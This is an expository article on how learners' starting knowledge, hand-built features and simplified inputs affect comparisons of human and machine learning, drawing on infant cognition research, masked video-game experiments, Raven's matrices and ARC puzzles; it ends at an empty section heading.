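# Built-in knowledge in comparisons of human and machine learning

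## Why starting knowledge matters when learners are compared

Researchers compare human and machine learning by giving a person and a computer program the same task. They usually measure either a final score, such as the share of puzzles solved, or the amount of practice needed to reach some level of skill. A learner that needs little practice has high sample efficiency. Psychologists use these comparisons to test theories of how people learn, and AI researchers use them to judge their systems' progress.

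AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In a typical comparison, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) sets the program's days of training against the years that human champions take, and concludes that it "learns much faster than human champions". AlphaZero did take less time, but it needed more games, playing millions when no person plays that many in a lifetime. Neither count covers what each learner started with. The program's designers had built the rules of each game into its search for good moves, while the champions had grown up handling objects, competing with other people and learning from teachers.

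A learner's result depends on the knowledge it starts with, its experience of the task, and how it turns the two into skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a developer can bring a machine to almost any level of skill, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. In both cases, the score is little evidence of the program's ability to handle anything new. One of Chollet's examples is a table that stores past situations with a good response to each, and meets a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. This is an extremely crude learning method, but with enough stored situations it will play a video game well.

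Knowledge and experience can also substitute for each other, so the timing of the measurement matters. According to *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), a theoretical study, concepts let people learn faster than machines because they help people ask the right questions, but this knowledge loses its value once data are abundant. Two learners with very different starting knowledge may therefore perform very differently after ten minutes of practice and almost the same after a year. A gap or a match between them is evidence about their learning methods only if we know what each learner knew at the start and what experience each has had.

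*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of program with 32 people who had learned unfamiliar video games. The learners differed in all three ingredients at once. Coloured squares stood for the objects in the games, and nobody explained the rules. The researchers counted the steps each learner took before its first win on a level, then measured how far the distribution of those counts was from the human one, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no difference. The distances were 3.07 and 3.22 for two neural networks that started with random settings and trained on the games themselves. The distance was 0.49 for EMPA, a program whose designers had given it the full vocabulary of rules from which such games are made. It was between 0.28 and 0.65 for eight language models, which had learned from large bodies of text but had no training on the games.

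Those figures may reflect differences in starting knowledge as well as in learning method. Botos and colleagues point out that every class of program had some information relevant to the games, and that broad prior knowledge makes the language models more like people facing a new game than the game-playing networks are. They tested part of this using brain scans of the players. A trained language model predicted the players' brain activity far better than the same model with random weights, which did about as badly as the game-playing networks. The trained model's advantage therefore came from what it had learned from text, not from its design. The practice counts have no such control, because a language model with random weights cannot follow instructions or play the games.

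### Assumptions in a network with random weights

A prior, or prior knowledge, is whatever a learner assumes or knows about a task before it sees any data from that task. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, countless curves pass through any three points that lie in a row, so someone who connects them with a straight line shows an inductive bias toward straight lines. The bias may come from knowledge, such as knowing that the points are the prices of one, two and three kilos of apples, or from something that involves no thought about the task, such as having a ruler.

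The machines that people describe as starting with nothing are mostly neural networks, programs that compute their output through many connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so its first outputs are noise. "From scratch" describes only the weights, since designers still choose the inputs, which parts of the network connect to which, and how the weights change after a mistake. Muhlstein (2020) argues in *The Relativity of Induction* that researchers' beliefs enter through each of these choices, that these beliefs come from earlier experience of what works, and that all learning therefore proceeds from some initial guess.

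People disagree about how much a design may contain before "from scratch" becomes misleading. The usual test case is the convolutional network, a design for image recognition that applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post last revised in January 2026, Byrnes defines learning from scratch as anything that begins with useless outputs and gradually becomes useful through a learning algorithm, however elaborate its wiring. A commenter objected that engineers turned to convolutional networks because plain networks, with random weights and every unit connected to every input, were poor at classifying images. The commenter argued that networks needed a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together in order to learn in reasonable time. Byrnes replied that the engineers had merely swapped one learning-from-scratch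 algorithm for another, and that learning from scratch and designed inductive biases are not opposites.

If "trained from scratch" refers only to a network's starting weights, a convolutional network does train from scratch, even though it starts with an assumption about images that a plain network lacks. But this definition excludes very little. It would even include a network whose learning rule, in its first step, set every weight to the value it has in an expert's network. The term is useful for describing how a network was trained, but it doesn't guarantee that a comparison with another learner is fair.

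An experiment with the Game of Hidden Rules shows why starting knowledge matters. In the game, a player moves coloured shapes from a six-by-six board into four corner buckets, and learns after each move only whether a secret rule allows it. In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) tested about 25 people per rule and two programs that learn by trial and error. The programs' networks began with random weights and no pretraining (earlier training on other data) "for a fair comparison". People found the four basic rules about equally hard; only one of the six pairs of rules differed significantly. The rule that sends each shape to its own bucket was much harder for the programs than the rest. They did best with the rule that sends each piece to the nearest bucket, although a random move succeeds a quarter of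 the time under either rule.

Pulick and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to how they had encoded the board. Nothing in the input marked stars in different cells as the same kind of thing, so the encoding favoured patterns of position. In a follow-up paper, *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) give networks the same board in two encodings. One encoding lists each piece as a unit with its colour, shape and position, so the network has less to learn about which features belong together. The networks train from scratch with both encodings.

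### Why data alone settle nothing about unseen cases

Every learner needs biases of some kind. The argument for this is called "no free lunch", after theorems that the mathematician David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, so four possibilities remain, and all four fit the six tastings perfectly.

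Whatever the learner now predicts, it will be right about both bowls in one of the four possibilities, about one bowl in two of them, and about neither in the last. On average it gets half right, the same as a coin flip or a learner that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen. The expectation that the last two bowls will be as bad as the first six therefore comes from the learner rather than the data.

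Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's own interpretation of his result, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The algorithms are equal on average only because the average gives every possible world the same weight, and assuming that weighting in effect assumes that learning is impossible. The result still supports the more modest claim that no procedure that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, and that every such procedure has an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with an entry for every function the learner might face, so success depends on how well the learner's assumptions line up with the world.

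Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that those assumptions need not be as specific as people often suppose. Real data are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, whereas almost all of the datasets in Wolpert's average are not. A general preference for simple patterns can therefore work in many fields. They found such a preference in image-recognition networks that they applied to tables of airline delays, and in language models with random, untrained weights, which favoured simple continuations of number sequences. Muhlstein argues that simplicity has no neutral definition, because the choice of description language determines which pattern has the shorter description. Both claims can be right, since the first is about the data that people happen to care about and the second is about logic. On either view, a model with random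 weights still has built-in assumptions.

### Ten switches and a lamp

For example, a box might have ten switches and a lamp, with each setting of the switches turning the lamp either on or off. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, settings. A program learns the box by recording each setting it observes in a table, along with the state of the lamp, and looking up the answer when that setting recurs. If the program assumes nothing about the box, it must see all 1,024 settings to know every answer. Even after seeing 1,023, it has only a 50% chance of guessing the last one correctly.

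Now suppose the designer knows that only the number of switches that are on matters, and adds a line of code that counts them. The program then files its observations by count. Counts run from 0 to 10, so the table has 11 rows, and 11 observations fill it if there is one for each count. The learning method is the same, but the program needs 1,013 fewer observations because of what the designer knew. Someone who saw only how many observations each program needed might well conclude that the second learns about ninety times as fast as the first.

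The assumption hurts performance when it is false. If the lamp simply follows the first switch, the counting program can get at most 638 of the 1,024 settings right, about 62%, however long it trains. The plain table eventually gets all of them right. A person would also bring assumptions to the box. They would probably start by flipping one switch at a time, which reflects a guess about how such boxes work.

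Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard learning methods as procedures with two inputs, the data and a model that contains the bias. On this description, it makes sense to ask how good a method is relative to a given model. But when a person is compared with a machine, the two rarely use the same model.

### Two opposite errors

Overlooking starting knowledge can lead to errors in either direction. One error is to credit a machine with what its designers knew. Chollet imagines an engineer who studies one type of IQ-test question, works out the solution and writes a program that applies it. The program passes, but only the engineer has used intelligence. Few people would make this mistake about a program of fixed instructions, but it is easier to make about something like the counting program, which does learn but whose decisive advantage comes from one line of code written before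 the learning starts.

The opposite error is to fault a machine for lacking what people were born with or learned earlier. Machine-learning researchers have compared their networks unfavourably with a child who can recognise giraffes after seeing one picture in a book. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, replies that the child has already had a continuous stream of sights from changing angles and parents who point at things and name them, as well as a brain shaped by evolution, which is in effect a pretrained model. Training a network from random weights may therefore be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept.

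That analogy is loose. Evolution encodes knowledge in genes slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time, which is why Chollet doubts that people are born with a vast store of specifically human knowledge. How much people know at birth is an empirical question, but the objection to the giraffe comparison holds whatever the answer, because the picture in the book was never the child's only data.

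A single experiment can lead to both errors. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the programs succeeded with positions partly because of the encoding their designers chose. The programs also lacked an idea that every adult player already had, that a star is a star wherever it lies, which partly explains their trouble with shapes.

### The format of ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles, to take starting knowledge into account. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The solver then gets a new input grid and must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 squares, and the squares come in ten colours. An answer counts only if every square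 is right.

The original ARC collection had 1,000 puzzles, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. Each puzzle had 3.3 example pairs on average, and solvers had three attempts at each test input. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a recent competition, describes a median of three pairs and a limit of two attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, so that practice on one should not reveal the rule of another.

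Three examples do not determine a puzzle's rule. A three-by-three output allows a billion colourings, and for each of them some rule exists that agrees with all the examples. People settle on the same answer because they share assumptions, and Chollet tried to list the ones the puzzles require. They come from core knowledge, the few systems for objects, agents, number and geometry that all humans are born with, according to one theory. A later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses the same list but replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

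## What people already know when a task begins

People who try an ARC puzzle or an unfamiliar video game draw on knowledge from both evolution and experience. Some of it comes from genes that shape the brain before it has seen anything. People learn the rest, such as that dropped cups fall and, some years later, that keys open doors. Some experiments now try to give a machine the same experience a child has from birth, but the machine would still lack any inborn knowledge unless its design or earlier training supplied it.

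The line between innate and learned knowledge is hard to draw. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, counts a mental system as innate if it already works when an infant first gets usable information about the things the system deals with, and as learned if such encounters shape it. One system can fit both definitions. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but each monkey still has to learn which face belongs to which individual.

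### Core knowledge

Chollet took the four systems on his list for ARC from core knowledge theory: objects, agents, number and geometry. Spelke, a leading proponent of the theory, lists six in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), adding social beings and separating places from geometry. The object system represents things as solid bodies that move along continuous paths and still exist when out of sight. The agent system represents people and animals as causing events and acting efficiently toward goals. The number system compares rough quantities. Newborns who hear a series of syllables look longer at a picture with a matching number of objects when the choice is between 4 and 12, but not between 4 and 8.

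These systems work automatically, and adults keep them without knowing it. Disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room look for a hidden toy in the corners that fit the room's shape, and ignore a brightly coloured wall that they could use to pick the right corner. Rats do the same. Many adults in a room without landmarks say they are guessing, yet they search only the corners that fit. Researchers therefore can't find out what people assumed about a task just by asking them.

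In the 1980s Philip Kellman and Spelke tested the object system with a rod and a block. They repeatedly showed four-month-old infants a straight rod with its middle hidden behind the block, until the infants lost interest. They then took the block away and showed, in turn, one whole rod and two short rods separated by a gap. Infants look longer at things that seem new to them, so longer looking at one display suggests that they had expected the other. The infants looked longer at the two short rods if the rod's visible ends had moved back and forth together, apparently because they had taken the ends for parts of one object. If the rod had stood still, they looked equally long at both displays.

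A later version put the infants in a moving chair. When the rod moved along with the chair, its image stayed in the same place in the infant's view, and the infants still perceived one object. When only the chair moved, they did not. The infants relied on the rod's movement through space rather than the movement of its image across the eye.

The object system also has gaps. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time, on opposite sides. When the researchers removed the screen and only one object was there, the infants showed no surprise, although they had noticed that the two looked different. Infants keep track of objects by where they are and how they move, and make little use of what kind of thing they are. If that is the inborn part, it would help a person notice that a video game contains separate things that stay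 put, but not that spikes are dangerous.

### What infants could learn in the first months

Infants can learn a lot in four months, so the rod experiment alone can't show that the object system is inborn. Newborns also perceive a partly hidden rod as whole, but only if it jumps rapidly from place to place. Spelke takes this as a sign that an evolutionarily old part of the brain supports this perception from birth. But learning could explain the difference between newborns and four-month-olds. *Prediction-learning in infants as a mechanism for gaze control during object exploration* (2014) argues that infants come to perceive objects as they get better at scanning a scene and predicting what they will see next.

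Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) go further in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*. They propose that human infants spend their long helpless period training much as a foundation model does, which is a large network trained on broad data before anyone gives it a particular job. The usual explanation for that period is that human babies are born with immature brains. Cusack and colleagues reject this because newborn human brains are not especially immature compared with those of other species. The same evidence can also support Spelke's view, since a brain that is already mature at birth could contain more inborn systems.

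Experiments with animals provide the best evidence for inborn knowledge, because researchers can control everything an animal has seen. Rats raised in darkness avoided a drop on their first day in the light, although it was covered with glass and safe to cross. Cats raised in darkness at first walked over both the deep and the shallow side, but after a few days they avoided the deep side, even though they had always crossed it safely. These tests concern depth perception, which Spelke distinguishes from core knowledge, but newly hatched chicks also perceive partly hidden objects as whole. One critic suggested that human fetuses might learn from light that reaches the womb. Spelke replied that chicks and dark-reared rats see at least as well as newborn humans without such exposure. Researchers can't raise a child in darkness, so the conclusion about people depends on how similar these animals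 are to us.

Shimon Ullman (2019), in *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence*, takes a position in between. He proposes that evolution supplies "proto concepts", simple detectors that train the rest of the brain. In a computer model of infant vision, a detector for one pattern of movement was enough for the model to learn to recognise hands. Recognising hands then helped it learn where people are looking, which helps infants work out what people want. The brain may also produce its own practice material. Before the eyes of fetal mice open, their retinas generate waves of activity that resemble what a walking animal sees. Spelke guesses that something similar might prepare infants for objects. If so, the knowledge would be innate by her definition, although the brain acquired it through a kind of training.

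Experiments on machines can also show what a learner could pick up without inborn concepts of objects. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting an internal summary of the missing parts of videos instead of their exact pixels. The test, IntPhys, consists of pairs of videos, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right, while networks with random weights did little better than chance. A smaller version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got over 70% on every kind of violation in the test. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge does not have to be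 hardwired.

That version had replayed its 128 hours about two thousand times, the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it is a poor model of a four-month-old. V-JEPA also did badly on other tests where solid objects collided or blocked one another. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of network on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. The network scored 50%, which is chance, on a harder test called IntPhys2, where people score 96%. A larger related network trained on over 1.7 million hours scored only 52%, so the type of video was probably not the main problem. The recordings also covered about two hours a week of each child's life, and left out touch and the child's control over its own movements.

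A passing score may not even show that a model remembers hidden objects. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, scored 84% on IntPhys. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from the model and checked whether its prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. In their main test, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball 92% of the time just after the ball disappeared, but 0% of the time about 0.3 seconds later. After 3,000 steps of extra training on artificial scenes of balls in boxes, the model's predictions kept a boxed ball in all scenes, up from 5%.

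A neural network can learn that hidden objects continue to exist, at least from scenes that someone designed to teach it. This doesn't establish how infants come to know the same thing.

### The genomic bottleneck

Whatever evolution supplies has to fit into the genome, which limits how much there can be. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. DNA has four kinds of letter, so each letter can hold two bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it can hold about six billion bits, which is less than one gigabyte.

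A complete wiring diagram of the brain would need far more information than the genome can hold. The brain has roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with over a thousand connections each, or about 10<sup>14</sup> in total. Specifying the target of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. The full list would take 37 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold if it encoded nothing else. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few more bits per connection.

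The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of neurons of any size. Small animals can do without such rules. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has room to list every connection.

The bottleneck limits the total amount of inborn knowledge, but each piece can still be specific. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Zador uses the bottleneck argument to support a large role for evolution. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, which leaves hardly any time for learning. He describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning, over generations, that prepares the fast inner loop in each animal's life.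 A network trained from random weights has to do the work of both loops, which is similar to Hernandez-Garcia's argument about the child and the giraffe.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, by Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), describes a working model of the idea. A main network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, learned to produce each of the main network's weights from labels on the two neurons that the weight connects. The researchers trained the main network a little, fitted the small network to its weights, replaced those weights with the small network's approximation, and repeated the cycle.

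About 2,000 numbers in the small network could generate about 600,000 weights in the large one. The large network got 94% of new digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the approach to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, and reported compressed networks that matched directly trained ones on both of its tasks.

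The compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. In a test by Shuvaev and colleagues with colour photographs, the network started at 76% correct and then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached 76% by training from random weights.

The head start also depended on the task. The "genome" for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Networks that went from photographs to house numbers benefited from inheriting the first two layers, which process simple visual features, but did worse when they inherited the last two.

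### A video game with its cues hidden

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps adults with a particular task. They redrew a video game so that players' knowledge no longer applied to what they saw.

One study began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess and has to avoid fire and enemies. Nobody told the players what the goal was or which figure they controlled. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that disguised everything in it, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions.

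The researchers also trained a program on both versions by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The only reward came at the end of the game, and standard methods were too slow to find it, so they used a program with artificial curiosity, which also gets a reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. It took about four million actions on each version. That was about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the first version and about 600 times as many as they needed on the second. Changing the textures removed more than half of the apparent human advantage, although neither the people nor the machine had become better or worse at learning.

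The main experiment used a larger game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. The player had to fetch the key and then reach the door, and any death sent them back to the start. The researchers recruited 120 players online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The rules, the layout and the shortest route were the same in all the versions below.

| Version | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Different game states visited |
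|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances and similarity masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All object cues masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Dubey and colleagues replaced every object with a block of plain colour to hide what the objects meant. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but in this version only 42 of the 120 players did. The plain blocks still stood out from the background, which gave players places to try. The decoy version removed this cue by covering every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing. In the reversed version, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like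 fire, and the key and the door looked like dangers.

An affordance is an action that a thing makes possible, such as climbing a ladder. The researchers masked affordances by filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders, while the key, the door and the enemy looked normal. Players were slow at first and sped up once they had worked out which texture would hold them. In the next version every platform and ladder had its own texture, so learning about one did not help with the others, and progress stayed slow all the way to the top. The hardest version combined all of these masks. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

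Dubey and colleagues use these times to rank the cues, with objects first and similarity second, followed by meanings and affordances. But the decoy version, which hides objects, also masks meanings, and the similarity version also masks affordances. Masking meanings alone added 2.5 minutes, and hiding objects as well added another 3.4. Masking affordances alone added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity as well added another 2.9. When each cue is measured by the time it added, the four are much closer together.

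These four additions come to 11.7 minutes, while masking everything at once added about 18. The cues probably overlap, so a player who loses one can use the others. The 20-minute average for the fully masked version is less reliable than the other averages. Many players gave up on that version, the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, and the experiment had a 30-minute limit. If the players who quit were those who struggled most, the true average is higher.

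### What the longer times measure

The players were adults, so the experiment can't separate inborn knowledge from learned knowledge. People clearly learn that keys open doors. The habit of investigating whatever stands out could come from core knowledge, everyday life or other video games. Dubey and colleagues point out that their ranking matches the order in which infants develop this knowledge. Infants have some notion of objects by two months and group similar things at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise individual objects, or tell a safe step from a cliff, until around 18 months. But knowledge that appears early may still be learned, and the ranking itself is uncertain.

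The masked games may also just be visually harder. The researchers checked this by training their curiosity-driven program on masked versions of the small game, because the large one was too hard for it. Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the program, but masking similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed.

Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's convolutional network, whose shared detectors apply what it learns about one ladder to others that look the same. Training a network without that design on the same versions would test the explanation. If they are right, the designers built some prior knowledge into a program that the paper's introduction describes as starting with none.

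This check has two weaknesses. The averages include only the five runs per version that succeeded, so they would not show whether a mask made more runs fail. The program also receives every pixel, whereas a person has to find a small figure against a busy background and may lose sight of it or get tired. A better control would be an equally cluttered version that leaves the cues intact. Two of the other changes avoided the problem because they left the pictures alone. Players took about three minutes when the arrow keys worked in reverse, and about the same when the researchers turned the whole game on its side so that things fell sideways.

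Physics and the arrow keys worked normally in the 20-minute version, and players knew that games have goals, so their results do not show how an adult without prior knowledge would do. The researchers made an even harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, but only they tried it. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

People playing a masked game still have the knowledge behind the hidden cues, but their assumptions no longer fit the game. They took longer when the pictures had reversed meanings than when the pictures had none, presumably because they kept acting on what the pictures suggested. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

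Masking what objects mean can still make a comparison fairer. Botos and colleagues used coloured squares in their games, which hid the objects' meanings from human players. The objects were still distinct, and those that looked alike behaved alike. People still learn quickly under such conditions. In *Language and Experience* (2025), both people and a program with hand-supplied game concepts learned most new games from little practice, while deep reinforcement learning and a language model on its own did not.

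Recent work has also applied the masking method to machines with knowledge from pretraining. *TextAtari* (2025) describes Atari games to language models in words, and in one condition replaces the familiar game terms so that the models have to reason from positions and numbers. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) takes its design directly from Dubey and colleagues. In its method, a game-playing program learns partly by reviewing its past experiences, and a pretrained model that understands images and text picks the ones worth repeating.

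The researchers changed only the pictures that this second model saw. In one version keys looked like lava, and in another abstract patterns covered everything. The game-playing program received the same input as before, but it learned more slowly and succeeded less often in both versions. Clutter may have made the pictures harder for the second model to read, but at least part of the program's speed had come from that model's knowledge of what keys and doors look like.

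## Hand-built features and simplified inputs

Designers can do part of a task before a machine starts on it. They decide what information the machine receives, which actions it can take and which results count toward its score. The program that counted switches got its advantage from that count, which was a hand-built feature, an input quantity that designers choose or compute in place of raw data. In many published systems, the designers gave the program each object's location or shape, while the people in the comparison had to see that for themselves.

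### Raven's matrices described in symbols

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test from the 1930s. A typical problem is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses from eight options to fill the gap. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) traces attempts to solve the test by computer back to the 1960s. Yang and Kunda explain that John Raven avoided words because some of the people he wanted to test could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. Psychologists value the test because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of ability.

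*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) describes two programs that solve Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. FAIRAVEN imitates an average student and BETTERAVEN an excellent one. In one easy problem, every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, along with dark, striped and clear lines. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle and slanted in the bottom. FAIRAVEN compares neighbouring cells in the top row. It pairs figures that have the same name, then pairs whatever is left over, and looks for rules that account for the differences. It does the same in the middle row and generalises the rules. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing cell needs a square, and the same reasoning gives it a dark, slanted line.

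Both programs read symbolic descriptions of the drawings rather than the drawings themselves. The researchers based their description of each cell on how people had described it, and even listed a figure's properties in the order people had mentioned them. The programs therefore started from the results of human vision. They also did no learning, because the researchers had written the possible types of rule into them.

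FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 problems, the same as the median of 12 students. BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best student. One of its extra rules covers figures that appear in exactly two of the three cells in a row. When the researchers removed that rule, BETTERAVEN failed nine more problems and dropped to FAIRAVEN's level. They warn against crediting the rule with the whole difference, because the program must also match a figure with an empty place to use it, and the same problems require keeping track of many goals. In another test, they made rules and goals compete for memory, so that holding more than three rules pushed out some goals. That version solved 11 fewer problems than the full program.

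The two programs were meant to explain why some students score higher than others. All the students could see squares and lines, so leaving out vision did little harm for that purpose. The omission matters much more if someone takes the programs' scores as evidence that a machine can do what the students did. Lovett and Forbus (2017), in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, object that picking out the right details may itself be part of the skill, and that hand-written descriptions may already arrange the details to make comparison easy. For example, FAIRAVEN matches figures by name, so whoever labels two figures "line" has already told the program that they probably belong together.

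### Raven's matrices from drawings and pixels

Lovett and Forbus built a program that works out most of its descriptions from drawings. It computes relations such as "inside" and "right of", groups similar figures together, and splits figures into edges when whole shapes don't match. It describes how the images change along one row, checks the description against the next row, and applies it to the last row. It got 56 of the 60 problems right on the standard test, which put it at the 75th percentile of American adults by norms from 1993. In the researchers' own test of students on the 36 harder problems, 40 students averaged 30 correct, which corresponds to about 54 on the full test.

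The students saw scans of the test, while the program was given versions that the researchers had redrawn in PowerPoint. The researchers drew each object in every problem as a separate shape, so they decided where one object ended and the next began. They also marked out the cells of the grid, and in one problem they replaced dashed lines with grey ones because the software couldn't recognise dashes. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) had described an earlier version of the model as computing all its representations automatically, but in the 2017 version, at least, a person separated the objects before that computation began.

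The program could revise this division, and some problems required it to. In one, the first image looks like a square with an X across it, and the next looks like an hourglass. To see the connection, the solver has to break both figures into lines and treat the first as an hourglass with two vertical lines added. People also found problems of this type harder, although only two of the 31 problems analysed were of this type. Most adults make the initial division into objects without effort, so their scores don't measure how hard that step would be for a machine.

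Another program worked directly on scanned images, without symbolic descriptions. It looked for a transformation, such as a rotation or a flip, that turned one image into the next. In *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices intelligence test*, Kunda, McGreggor and Goel (2013) reported that it solved 33 to 38 of the 60 standard problems, depending on its configuration. Typical 9- to 11-year-olds score at that level. The program solved 18 to 23 fewer problems than Lovett and Forbus's, but the two differ in much more than their input, so the gap doesn't measure how much the redrawing helped.

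Neural networks need far more practice problems than Raven's test contains, so researchers wrote software to generate them. In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on 1.2 million generated puzzles. The networks received the pixels of eight images from the grid and eight possible answers. The best design got 62.6% of new puzzles right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the training also included labels for the rules behind each puzzle, the score rose to 76.9%. On puzzles whose colours and sizes lay outside the range used in training, the network trained without those labels got about 17%.

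These networks did more of the visual processing than the 1990 programs, though someone had still cut each puzzle into separate images for them. Carpenter and colleagues describe the ability that Raven's test measures as the ability to deal with novelty, but a puzzle was hardly novel to networks that had trained on a million similar ones. Yang and Kunda point out that psychologists justify the test by showing that people's scores correlate with other measures of their abilities. Unless someone shows that the test also measures intelligence in machines, they argue, a machine's score is evidence only that it can solve these problems.

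### Finding the answer without the puzzle

Generating puzzles automatically also created a shortcut. RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 puzzles released in 2019, made each wrong option by changing one property of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a medium-sized grey triangle. Two of the wrong options change its size, two change its colour and three change its shape. Six of the eight options are then medium-sized, six are grey and five are triangles. A solver can find the answer by taking the most common value of each property, without looking at the grid.

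Sheng Hu and colleagues showed this by training networks on the options alone, and the networks got more than 70% of the RAVEN puzzles right. They then built I-RAVEN, a corrected version that balances the options so that no value is more common than another, and the same networks fell to about chance. A network given the whole puzzle had scored 91% on RAVEN, above the human volunteers' score of 84%, but it got only 46% on I-RAVEN. Barrett's team had run a similar check on its own puzzles. A network that saw only the options got 22%, so the options in those puzzles revealed much less about the answer.

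People also use the answer options. Carpenter and colleagues found that lower-scoring students sometimes looked through the options before working out the rules, while higher-scoring students usually worked out the answer first and then searched for it. But unlike the machines, people had no chance to learn from thousands of puzzles how the wrong answers are constructed.

With large language models, researchers returned to giving machines symbolic descriptions. In 2025 Giacomo Camposampiero, Michael Hersche and colleagues gave models I-RAVEN puzzles as lists of numbers for each figure's shape, size and colour instead of as images. OpenAI's o3-mini got 86.6% right. When the researchers made the puzzles longer, increased the range of values and made the numbers uncertain, as the output of an imperfect vision system would be, its score dropped to 17.0%. Several generations of models have replaced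 o3-mini since then, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that success on a clean description may not carry over to the kind of description that real vision would supply.

By 2026 ARC had become the better-known test of this kind. Solvers have to construct the answer, so they have no answer options to exploit. However, researchers still usually give language models the grids as rows of digits, while people see coloured squares.

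### What the Atari agent received

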